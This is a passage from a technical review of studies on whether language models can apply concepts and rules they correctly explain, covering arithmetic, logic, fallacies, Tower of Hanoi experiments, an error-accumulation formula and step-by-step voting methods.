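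Models that passed a test requiring only a correct definition had a success rate of 0.19. When the test also required four correct classifications, the rate for models that passed rose to 0.40, which the researchers call a modest gain.

However, ten right answers out of ten is a demanding standard. A model with a 72.5% chance of getting each question right, whatever the concept, would get all ten right only 4% of the time. Its earlier answers would not predict its later ones, so requiring correct earlier answers as well as the keystone would not raise that rate. The actual rate was much higher than 4% and rose with each added requirement, which suggests that models had mastered some concepts much better than others.

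A simple statistical model comes close to these results. Suppose a language model's accuracy on different concepts is spread evenly between 50% (guessing) and 100%. The chance of ten right answers in a row would be 18%, rising to 34% for concepts on which the language model had already answered four questions correctly. The observed figures were 19% and 40%. The match doesn't prove that accuracy is spread this way, but it shows that numbers like these can arise without a sharp division between concepts a language model understands and concepts it only appears to understand.

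On the same assumption, a model would need to answer about 89 questions correctly in a row to have a 90% chance of getting the next ten right. Exams for people rarely include nearly that many questions about one concept. If people's accuracy were usually close to either chance or 100%, a few questions would be enough to tell which. The keystone argument depends on something like this, but the study contains no results from people that could confirm it.

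*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, questions whether "illusion" is the right word for what Mancoridis and colleagues found. It suggests that models may really have some of the capacities that come with understanding, but that these are less well coordinated than people would expect. That fits the simulation fairly well, since a model that gets 80% of questions about haikus right has some ability to recognise them, even if its definition led us to expect more.

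### The missing human results

The only evidence in the paper that people would find the questions easier is its selection of strange mistakes. Some are very persuasive. In one, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. When then asked for the length of the missing side in a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it answered 4, although 4 and 2 add up to only 6.

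But the researchers chose the examples for this purpose, and the triangle inequality is not among the 32 concepts. The Mistral model that offers "glow" and "leather" as a near rhyme in another example was not among the seven models in the main test.

There are only 290 classification questions, so testing people on them would not be very expensive. Economics students could answer the ones on game theory and English students the ones on poetry. For the Reddit posts, the psychologists' judgements could provide part of a baseline by counting how often each one disagreed with the other two. If experts differed on 25% of the labels, the models' error rate of 35% would seem much less serious than if experts differed on 5%.

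People would probably do better than these models on the haiku and the triangle, but it is less clear that they would on naive cynicism in Reddit posts or a game with a specified mixed-strategy equilibrium. Separate human scores for each concept would therefore be more useful than an overall score.

### Similar tests with other concepts

A few months before the potemkin paper, Yu, Liu and colleagues tested models on physics concepts in *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025). They represented physical phenomena as abstract patterns in grids, so that models could not rely on memorised text. The patterns showed core phenomena, applications and more distant analogies.

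Yu and colleagues checked whether the models understood the physics but were confused by the grids. GPT-4o was familiar with the grid format but still did badly on the physics questions. Text-only models did not improve significantly when given examples in the same format or trained further on it. The potemkin benchmark would benefit from a similar check, such as a separate test of syllable counting to show how many of the haiku errors come from counting and how many from a failure to use the definition.

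*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) makes a related comparison for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, feel or intend. Explicit questions ask about a character's mental state, such as whether Anna knows that the milk has gone off. Applied questions ask what follows from it, such as whether she will pour it into her tea. The gap is a simple difference:

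gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

Unlike the potemkin rate, this measure counts a model's failures on the explicit questions, but it compares two averages without checking whether the model got both questions about the same character right. The applied questions also require other knowledge, such as whether Anna takes milk in her tea, so a positive gap may partly reflect a lack of that knowledge. A gap near zero can mean that a model is good at both kinds of question or bad at both, so the paper also reports both accuracies.

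Singh's study of competing firms is closer to the potemkin design, although the concepts are harder for the models to state. Across five ways of prompting, Singh found that GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy in 37 of 135 responses and carried it out in only one. It therefore failed after 36 of the 37 correct descriptions, or 97%, which is far above any overall rate in the potemkin benchmark. The task is also much harder to get right than classification, since a model has to work out a location and price. With so few correct descriptions and almost no correct actions, these results can't show whether describing the strategy made the model more likely to follow it.

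## Stating rules of arithmetic and logic and getting single instances wrong

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o both said 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Yet when asked how to compare decimals, both gave the correct method, which is to line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right.

Here the method takes only two steps:

| Place | 9.90 | 9.11 | Result |
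|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 9 | 9 | Equal, so continue |
| Tenths | 9 | 1 | 9 is more than 1, so 9.9 is larger |

A model can wrongly judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.9 by reading the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers and comparing 11 with 9. Software versions are ordered this way, with 9.11 coming after 9.9, and GPT-4o's justification for its answer referred to version numbers.

Claude made its mistake at a different step. It correctly wrote that 90 hundredths is greater than 11 hundredths, which means that 9.9 is larger, but then concluded that 9.11 is larger. It also calculated that 9.11 − 9.9 = 0.21, when the answer is −0.79. Borrowing from the ones column to subtract the tenths, then forgetting to reduce the ones, would give 0.21.

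When Claude used the same two numbers as a teaching example, it correctly concluded that 9.90 > 9.11. So it could compare them, but whether it did depended on the question. This may be partly because a worked example requires the columns to come first, while a direct question lets a model commit to an answer and justify it afterwards. Zhang doesn't report how often either model made the mistake, so the example shows that this gap can occur but not how common it is.

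### Multiplying with the method written out

In Zhang's own experiment, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o had to multiply pairs of five-digit and ten-digit numbers without tools. They first tried to calculate the answers directly. Zhang also asked them to write instructions for breaking such problems into steps and, separately, to follow correct instructions they were given. For 93,810 × 24,592, the instructions they were given split the second number into 20,000 + 4,000 + 500 + 90 + 2, and the models had to calculate five partial products and add them.

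| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five digits, direct | 10.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Five digits, method supplied | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Ten digits, direct | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten digits, method supplied | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 21 |

All three models could write suitable instructions for the five-digit multiplication problems, but GPT-4o solved only one, which is good evidence of a gap between explaining the method and applying it. It got at least 95% of the partial products right but made a mistake in the final sum in all 19 failures. Claude's accuracy rose from 10.5% to 100% when the method was in its context. This counts against Zhang's theory that instruction and execution use separate pathways, at least if the theory means that instructions cannot guide execution.

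With ten-digit numbers, Claude and Gemini still got at least 95% of the partial products right but every final sum wrong. Zhang's sample prompt breaks up the multiplication but leaves the addition as one step. For ten-digit numbers, that step means adding ten numbers of up to 20 digits, which is much harder than multiplying by a single digit. A person who tried to write down the total without working through the columns would probably fail too. GPT-4o's explanation was itself faulty at this length, since only 65% of the steps in its instructions were right.

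### Looking for the gap inside a model

Zhang also examined the internal representations of a much older model, LLaMA2-7B-chat. The test used 250 arithmetic problems, each written as an instruction, as an equation such as 56 × 76 = 4256, and as a short story that included the answer. The model represents each text as a long list of numbers. Zhang plotted these lists as points in two dimensions with a technique called t-SNE, and the instructions appeared in different regions from the equations and stories.

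These maps are easy to overread because t-SNE tries to keep close neighbours together but does not preserve larger distances, so the space between two clusters may mean little. Zhang acknowledges that the projection may miss relevant structure, and also measured the distances between the average representations without projecting them. The instructions were again further from the other two kinds of text than those two were from each other.

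That measurement avoids the distortion of the map, but it doesn't show that the model uses separate processes to explain and to calculate. The instructions differ from the equations in wording and length, which could explain the separation, just as recipes would presumably cluster separately from restaurant menus. The equations also already contained their answers, so the model was reading results rather than calculating them. A more informative test would record a model's internal states while it explains and while it calculates, then check whether greater separation predicts more errors.

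### Applying a formula that the model wrote

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) tested whether the same models could both state a rule and apply it, using 214 pairs of grade-school word problems. In one problem, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to express the solution as a formula, (a − b − c)d. It then received its own formula and a second problem with the same structure, about a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps 89 and 53 for other purposes and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = 3,485.

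Alibaba's Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It then solved the second problem in 181 of those 191 cases, or 95%. When the numbers in the second problem were much larger, it solved only 90, or 47%.

The formulas were equally good in both conditions, so the drop comes from the numbers. A model might put the right values into the formula and then multiply them incorrectly, which would be an arithmetic error rather than a failure to see how the formula applies. Letting the model use a calculator after substituting the values would help distinguish the two.

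Qwen3-8B solved almost as many of the problems directly as Qwen3-32B did (90.2% against 91.6%). But when the models had to write a formula and apply it, the smaller model got 72.0% right and the larger one 86.9%. A benchmark that recorded only direct answers would miss most of this difference.

Barman and colleagues also gave models a rule for adding two numbers one column at a time and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. The other 66 had mistakes in the written steps, so a correct sum is weak evidence that a model has applied the rule it was given.

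Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, asked GPT-4o to describe the concepts behind algebra exercises it had got wrong because of conceptual errors, and it usually did so accurately. For example, it could recite the rational root theorem but made the wrong judgement when a problem swapped the numerator and denominator. Under the theorem, if a polynomial with integer coefficients has a root p/q in lowest terms, then p divides the constant term and q divides the leading coefficient, as with 2x − 3 and its root 3/2.

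This shows a gap on particular exercises, but not how often a good description goes with a wrong answer, because Gao and colleagues give no rate and looked only at exercises the model had failed. *Atomic Thinking of LLMs* (2025) reports scores for a slightly different comparison. DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.5 at recognising mathematical definitions and 76.4 at filling in missing properties. However, recognising a definition is easier than stating one, and the scores are averages that are not matched concept by concept.

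### Addition without graded explanations

Many studies test only whether models can apply a rule and assume the models could explain it. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on adding two whole numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99.8% of ordinary sums right, but only 7.5% when other symbols replaced the digits. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 98.9% to 16.1%.

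These drops are striking because the rule doesn't depend on what the digits look like. However, the second task also requires translating between symbols and digits, so a model could add correctly and still make mistakes in the translation.

Yan and colleagues also found that models often got A + B right and B + A wrong, which they take as evidence that the models don't really understand addition. Llama 3.1 8B showed this pattern on up to 13,324 of 50,000 pairs, or 27%. But it got only about 43% of all sums right. Random errors would produce the pattern in about 25% of pairs (0.43 × 0.57), so the result shows little more than that the model was bad at addition.

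In one condition, Yan and colleagues had models explain their approach before adding, and accuracy stayed about the same. They did not grade the explanations, so the models may have explained the method correctly and then failed to use it, or they may have explained it badly.

### Family relations

For relational and logical inference, Zhang relies on other researchers' experiments. In one, GPT-4 correctly answered 79% of questions about celebrities' parents, such as who Tom Cruise's mother is, but only 33% of the reverse questions, such as who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. Zhang's summary table shows a larger gap because it compares the 79% with 7%, a figure from a separate experiment on models trained on invented facts.

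It is also doubtful that this is a failure to apply a rule. The model has to retrieve a name from memory, and it might fail to do so even if it can correctly state that a mother's male child is her son.

Another example avoids this problem by supplying all the facts. Alice has four sisters and one brother, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is five, because Alice is also his sister, but leading models of the time often got it wrong. In a third experiment, on family trees, models scored 47% to 100% at judging whether someone had a father but 0% to 49% at judging whether someone was an uncle. The models could very probably have defined "uncle", but Zhang doesn't report definitions from them, so the experiment doesn't measure a gap between explaining the concept and applying it.

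### Rules of inference

Logic textbooks distinguish four simple arguments that begin with a conditional, such as "If it rained, the ground is wet":

| Argument | Second premise | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | It rained | The ground is wet | Yes |
| Modus tollens | The ground is not wet | It did not rain | Yes |
| Affirming the consequent | The ground is wet | It rained | No |
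| Denying the antecedent | It did not rain | The ground is not wet | No |

The last two are invalid because something else, such as a sprinkler, could have made the ground wet.

Models can explain rules of arithmetic and logic. *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026) includes a model's description of modus tollens, with the correct form, a procedure for applying it and an example. In the example, people who forget their umbrellas get wet in the rain, and someone stayed dry, so that person did not forget their umbrella. This is evidence only that the model can explain the rule, though writing a correct example is a simple form of application.

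*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), in which models check formal proofs, contains a clearer failure. One step uses disjunctive syllogism, the rule that "P or Q" and "not P" together imply Q. The premises are "either not-D, or C implies A" and "D", so C implies A.

The model correctly stated that the second premise must be the complement of one of the two alternatives. It then wrongly rejected the step, stating that the complement of not-D had to be not-not-D rather than D. Two statements are complements if either is the negation of the other, so D is the complement of not-D.

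So the model stated the rule correctly and misapplied it within the same piece of reasoning. It may instead have misunderstood the word "complement", in which case its explanation was only superficially correct. Asking it to define the word separately would help decide between these interpretations.

*JustLogic* (2025) gives similar examples from Llama3-70B. In one, the model correctly chose disjunctive syllogism but drew the opposite of the correct conclusion. In another, it invoked modus tollens where the rule did not apply. However, naming a rule demonstrates less knowledge than stating it, and the paper uses these cases to illustrate types of error, so they do not show how often such errors occur.

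Accuracy rates are available only for applying the rules, not for stating them, and they can be hard to interpret. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) reports that Llama-3-70B was right only 67% of the time when asked whether one can infer from a statement, such as that Jane is watching a show, that the same statement is true. Its accuracy fell to 38% when the question was whether one can infer that the statement is certain.

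The paper counts "yes" as the correct answer every time, so a model that tends to agree will do well without using any logic. The answer to the second question is also debatable. In standard modal logic, the rule for adding "necessarily" applies to statements provable from logic alone, not to every true premise, so a careful logician might answer "no".

### Valid arguments with implausible conclusions

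An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All birds can fly, and penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is valid, though its conclusion is false. "All mammals breathe, and all dogs breathe, so all dogs are mammals" is invalid, though its conclusion is true.

People tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject others, which psychologists call a content effect. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which language models behaved similarly. Given syllogisms, they preferred plausible conclusions whether or not those conclusions followed from the premises. Later work found the same tendency for several rules of propositional logic. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) cites evidence that models are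 significantly more accurate on syllogisms with plausible conclusions.

Measuring how plausibility affects judgments of validity requires scoring valid and invalid arguments separately. Someone who judged arguments only by plausibility would be right about every plausible valid argument and every implausible invalid one, and wrong about the rest. With equal numbers of each type, this person would score 50% on both plausible and implausible arguments, so comparing those two averages would not reveal the effect.

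A 2026 competition, SemEval Task 11, was built around this problem. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), its 960 syllogisms are balanced across the four combinations of validity and believability. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring formula, in which CE is the content effect, an average of the differences in accuracy between the groups:

combined score = accuracy ÷ (1 + ln(1 + CE))

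A system with no content effect keeps its full accuracy, since ln(1) = 0, while a larger effect lowers the score.

Fu, He and colleagues (2026) got a perfect score of 100 on the main task with a system that uses text-matching rules and a language model to convert each syllogism into a standard form, then looks the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. The language model never judges whether an argument is valid. This suggests that converting sentences to their logical form is not the main obstacle, and that plausibility causes more errors when a model has to judge the argument itself.

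Content effects would suit a direct test of the gap, because validity, by definition, does not depend on whether the conclusion is believable. A researcher could ask a model to define validity, then have it judge valid and invalid arguments with both believable and unbelievable conclusions, and count its errors where validity and believability conflict.

### Identifying fallacies

Affirming the consequent is a formal fallacy, meaning its structure is wrong whatever the argument is about. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) contrasts formal fallacies with informal ones, which depend on meaning and context. A false dilemma, for example, presents two options as the only ones when there are others, so detecting it requires knowing what the others are.

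In *Follow My Lead*, Wang, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe models as poor at classifying fallacies and report that the models improved significantly when instructions divided the task into simple yes-or-no questions. For a false dilemma, one might ask whether the argument offers only two options and whether others exist. Answering such questions is much like applying a definition one clause at a time, so the improvement may mean that models know the definitions but don't work through them unprompted. But the researchers supplied the steps, so the questions may also have taught the models something they didn't know.

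The fallacy labels make such results harder to interpret. *Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) points out that researchers have no agreed way of classifying fallacies and existing categories overlap. One scheme has both a "Factual Error" category and a "Lame Jokes" category for failures of general knowledge or common sense. A model could define both categories correctly, give a reasonable answer and still be marked wrong. Formal fallacies are better for testing the gap, because anyone can check whether an argument about rain and wet ground affirms the consequent.

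## Tower of Hanoi with the solution method supplied

Claude and Gemini could follow a written method for multiplying five-digit numbers but not ten-digit ones, partly because the final addition got much harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, a bigger puzzle takes more moves, but each move is as simple as before. The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The aim is to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

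The standard solution is recursive, meaning that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller copies of it:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
3. Move the n − 1 disks from the middle peg onto the largest disk.

The method solves the puzzle for n − 1 disks twice and moves the largest disk once, so the number of moves is T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes 1 move, so two take 3, three take 7, and n take 2^n − 1. No solution is shorter, because the largest disk cannot move until all the others are on a single peg, and they must then all move again to end up on top of it. Eight disks take 255 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

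### Accuracy as disks are added

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. They also tested DeepSeek-V3, and Claude without its long chain of thought. They collected 25 answers from each model for each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. An answer was correct if every move was legal and the stack ended up on the third peg, even if it took more moves than necessary.

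With its chain of thought, Claude was almost perfect on five disks (31 moves). The reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks and was close to zero with a few more. Their chains of thought also got shorter on puzzles this hard, although the models had plenty of tokens left.

Shojaee and colleagues then added pseudocode for the recursive solution to the prompt, so the models only had to carry it out. Accuracy fell at about the same number of disks as before. This is surprising if the hard part is finding the method, but much less so if the models already knew it, since the pseudocode would then add nothing.

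To test that objection, the researchers repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which red and blue checkers on a line swap sides. Supplying pseudocode did not help there either, but the pseudocode described a search that tries every possible move and backs out of dead ends, so following it takes far more work than writing down the solution. Giving models a rule for choosing the right move would have better tested whether they can follow instructions.

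### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the puzzles were too long for the models' output limits. Claude Opus wrote most of the reply. According to The Decoder, Lawsen meant it as a joke and it contained many mistakes. People still took it as a serious rebuttal, and its main points are easy enough to check.

At Lawsen's corrected figure of about 10 tokens per move, listing the moves takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. The 64,000-token limit therefore rules out 13 disks, and perhaps 12 if the chain of thought is long, but not eight. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) assume 12 tokens per move, which is still only 3,060 tokens for eight disks.

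Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short anyway. In one example, a model wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But an answer that stops early should still be correct up to that point. Shojaee and colleagues usually found an illegal move at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

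Asking for less text at a time did not solve the problem. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro give a few moves per prompt, then continue from the resulting position. The model still struggled at around eight disks.

### River crossings that nobody could solve

Lawsen was right about an error in another of the Apple puzzles. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. The original study included larger groups and counted every answer for them as a failure.

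Shojaee and colleagues have since removed these cases. They point out that models mostly failed with three or more pairs, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 crossings.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three. With four seats, one pair can ferry the others over, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs but only repeats the same two trips. The number of moves is therefore a poor way to compare the difficulty of different puzzles, or even of different versions of the same puzzle.

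### Writing a program instead of the moves

Lawsen also asked four models for a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. The models usually wrote a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate.

One of the four was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose accuracy had also collapsed in the Apple study. It could write a correct procedure for any number of disks but could not reliably carry it out for eight. If a program counts as an explanation, this is a very clear gap between explaining and applying.

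Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so producing one is weak evidence of understanding. They compare producing one to using software in an exam on integration. That is a good reason not to allow programs in their test. But if the models know the method, even by rote, their failures on the move list are evidence about how well they execute it, not about whether they can work out a solution.

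Many people also make mistakes on the long move list for eight disks, according to *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a commentary in Communications of the ACM that largely sides with the Apple study. A person with pencil, paper and enough patience would presumably do better, but Shojaee and colleagues did not test this.

### Turning off the randomness

Models normally choose each token partly at random, so one unlucky choice among thousands could ruin a solution. Setting a model's "temperature" to zero makes it always choose the most probable token. Shojaee and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1, which failed at eight disks. With random sampling, it solved 18.2% of eight-disk attempts and failed only at nine. They conclude that sampling is not the main cause of the collapse.

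The comparison is weaker than it looks because the eight-disk puzzle has only one starting position. At temperature zero, a model should give nearly the same answer every time, so 25 attempts provide little more evidence than one. A model with an 18% success rate would fail a single attempt 82% of the time.

Setting the temperature to zero also removes only the randomness in choosing a token, so the model will still make mistakes if its ratings of the tokens become less accurate as the text gets longer. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* criticises the Apple study for overlooking mundane explanations, and an accumulation of small errors is a plausible one.

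### A formula for accumulating errors

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, turned this idea into a formula. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use a mechanism called attention to decide how much each earlier token should influence the next one. In a long list of digits or moves, only a few tokens matter at each step. Raju and Netrapalli propose that models also give a little weight to the irrelevant ones, and that the resulting errors add up. Their formula for accuracy is

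a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc^(2α))) ÷ Γ(q/2)

- **a** is the chance that the whole output is correct.
- **c** is the length of the task, such as the number of moves or digits.
- **r** is the noise rate, which sets how soon errors become a problem.
- **q** is the number of independent directions an error can take, roughly the number of plausible wrong tokens.
- **α** describes how errors combine. It is 1/2 if they are independent and 1 if they reinforce each other. Raju and Netrapalli set it to 1.
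- **γ(s, x)** is the integral of t^(s−1)e^(−t) from 0 to x, and **Γ(s)** is the same integral from 0 to infinity, so their ratio lies between 0 and 1.

The derivation rests on four assumptions:

1. On a given task and prompt, the model behaves like a small transformer whose settings are slightly different from those of an ideal one that makes no mistakes.
2. It outputs a wrong token when the difference between its internal result and the ideal one, a vector, is longer than some threshold τ.
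3. The longest such error vector in an answer has q components, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v.
4. This variance grows with the length of the task: v = σ²c^(2α), where σ is a constant.

The answer is correct if the squares of the q components add up to less than τ². The chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared normal variables, gives the probability of this as the formula above with r = qσ²/τ². rc^(2α) is the average squared length of the error divided by the squared threshold. Errors become common when this ratio gets close to 1.

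With q = 2 and α = 1, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). If r = 0.0001, accuracy is about 0.98 for 50 moves, 0.63 for 100 and 0.22 for 200. If each move had the same independent chance of error, accuracy would fall much more slowly, from 0.98 at 50 moves to about 0.93 at 200.

The fall looks steeper still when the horizontal axis shows disks, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. These are the values for the same invented parameters:

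| Disks | Moves | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | over 99% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1% |

This closely resembles the collapse in the Apple study, but the process doesn't change at seven or eight disks. The same process makes a model succeed almost every time with five disks and fail almost every time with ten.

For very long tasks, x = q/(2rc^(2α)) is small, so e^(−t) is close to 1 over the whole range of integration and γ(q/2, x) is approximately x^(q/2) ÷ (q/2). Since x is proportional to c^(−2α), x^(q/2), and therefore accuracy, falls as c^(−αq). In the example, doubling the length eventually divides accuracy by four. The paper's main text gives the exponent as −2αq, which would mean dividing by 16, but the expansion in its appendix agrees with −αq.

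### How well the formula fits

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with about 200,000 prompts. The eight tasks were:

- reversing a list
- applying a chain of linear functions
- choosing non-adjacent numbers with the largest sum
- the Tower of Hanoi
- ordinary addition
- addition by a prescribed method
- binary addition
- multiplication

In the Hanoi task, the models had to give the first c moves for 10 disks. The disks had shuffled labels so that reciting a memorised solution would not work. The prompt supplied a rule in which the position of the last 1 in the move number's binary form gives the disk to move. For example, 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so move 12 moves the third-smallest disk. Each disk travels around the pegs in the same direction every time.

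Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, and it followed the formula closely. The fitted curves fall to 50% at about 130 moves for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69 for Flash and 37 for R1. Raju and Netrapalli take this as evidence that the models fail because small errors accumulate, not because their reasoning fails.

The formula also fitted most of the other results well. It failed completely for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for different lengths, which would violate their first assumption. When they specified a method and avoided the word "addition", the model's results fitted the formula.

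The good fits support the idea of accumulating errors, but they are not decisive, even with 200,000 prompts. Raju and Netrapalli fitted r and q separately for every model and task, and two adjustable numbers can match many smoothly falling curves. On average, α = 1/2 fitted as well as α = 1, so the data do not show whether errors reinforce each other. The interpretation of q as the number of directions an error can take is also doubtful in places. For Pro's addition by the prescribed method, q came out at 0.56, which is less than one direction.

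The parameters also depend heavily on the prompt. The values for R1 imply a success rate of about 0.2% at 255 moves, whereas Shojaee and colleagues measured 18.2% on the eight-disk puzzle, which also takes 255 moves. One possible reason is that R1 had partly memorised the usual solution, which the shuffled labels made useless. The prompts differed in other ways too, so this is only a guess.

### Labelling the digits

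If models fail because they attend to the wrong tokens, labelling the tokens should help. Raju and Netrapalli tested this by asking Flash to multiply numbers as polynomials, with a power of x marking each digit's place. To calculate 34 × 25, the model would multiply 3x + 4 by 2x + 5 to get 6x² + 23x + 20, then carry the tens to get 850.

Flash was more accurate with this prompt than Pro was with the ordinary one. The task was to multiply 7,869 by numbers of different lengths. The fitted curves imply that Flash's accuracy fell to 50% at about 17 digits with this prompt, compared with 8 digits for Flash and about 12 for Pro with the ordinary prompt.

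The labels may not account for all of the improvement, because the new prompt also split the work into smaller steps and included an instruction to check conversions carefully. The ordinary prompt left the final addition as a single step, and GPT-4o made its mistakes at that step in Zhang's multiplication experiment. Testing a version with the same small steps but no powers of x would help separate these explanations.

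### One move at a time

Starting afresh for every move is another way to limit the build-up of errors, but breaking up the task is not enough by itself. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 move disks through a program that blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each move. Both models collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution, often because they kept returning to earlier positions. However, Su and colleagues ran each test only once, did not supply a method, and kept the full history of moves in the prompt.

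In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without a long chain of thought. For each move, they gave it only a strategy, the current position and the previous move, with no earlier history. That is enough information to follow a simple rule. The smallest disk moves on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and the turns in between use the only legal move with another disk.

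A program collected several answers for each move and accepted an answer when it was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong. The system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

The voting is what makes this possible. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it gets k votes ahead first with probability

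1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

A model working alone with an error rate of one in 1,000 would make about 1,000 mistakes in a million moves. If a move needs a three-vote lead to be accepted, the chance of accepting a wrong one is about one in a billion, and the chance of any mistake in the whole puzzle is roughly 0.1%.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues checked 10,000 moves twice and found none that the model got wrong both times, although one move in the full run took 18 rounds of voting. The result shows that even a modest model can apply the rule very reliably to one position. But the surrounding program tracked the position and repeated the procedure, so the model did not carry out the whole solution by itself.

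*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gave models the strategy and compared three ways of producing the solution: writing it all at once, restarting from the current position whenever the model stopped, and making each move in a separate prompt. Separate prompts generally worked best on both the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The main exception was GPT-5.2, which did better with restarts on larger puzzles.

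In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any single move, which is low enough for voting to work. Most of its errors came from choosing the wrong move. In Checker Jumping, once there were 12 checkers of each colour, it was wrong more than half the time on a few hard steps, so voting could not fix them. It usually chose a suitable move but miscopied the board, for instance by dropping one checker from a long row of the same colour.

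Pushkin and Abbé's own method, also called LEAD, checks whether several separate answers agree. If they don't, the model predicts eight steps ahead from both the current and previous positions, and the method takes a vote among these predictions. With 12 checkers of each colour, this raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% with ordinary voting to 56%, but used more than four times as many tokens. The solution has only 168 moves, so a puzzle far shorter than the million-move Tower of Hanoi can still be much harder to execute.

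Which steps are hard also depends on where the model starts. GPT-5.2 got one Checker Jumping step right only half the time when the prompt began at that step, but every time when it began two steps earlier. The rule and the correct move were the same in both cases.

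## Long procedures made of easy steps

A model solving the Tower of Hanoi has to work out which move comes next, even when the prompt gives the method. In two other experiments, the prompt supplies every fact and lists every step, so the model only has to do a lookup or a single arithmetic operation at each step.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the prompt named one or more words, and the model had to add their numbers to a running total. The task thus provided both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the words named at each turn).

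Suppose the dictionary includes alone = 46, doubt = −64 and adult = 84:

| Turn | Word | Correct total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | alone | 0 + 46 = 46 |
| 2 | doubt | 46 − 64 = −18 |
| 3 | adult | −18 + 84 = 66 |

Suppose a model answers 46, −20 and 64. The last total is wrong only because of the mistake at turn 2, since −20 + 84 is 64. Sinha and colleagues therefore count turn 3 as correct when they measure accuracy per turn. The run still fails, because a successful run has no mistakes.

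### From accuracy per step to horizon length

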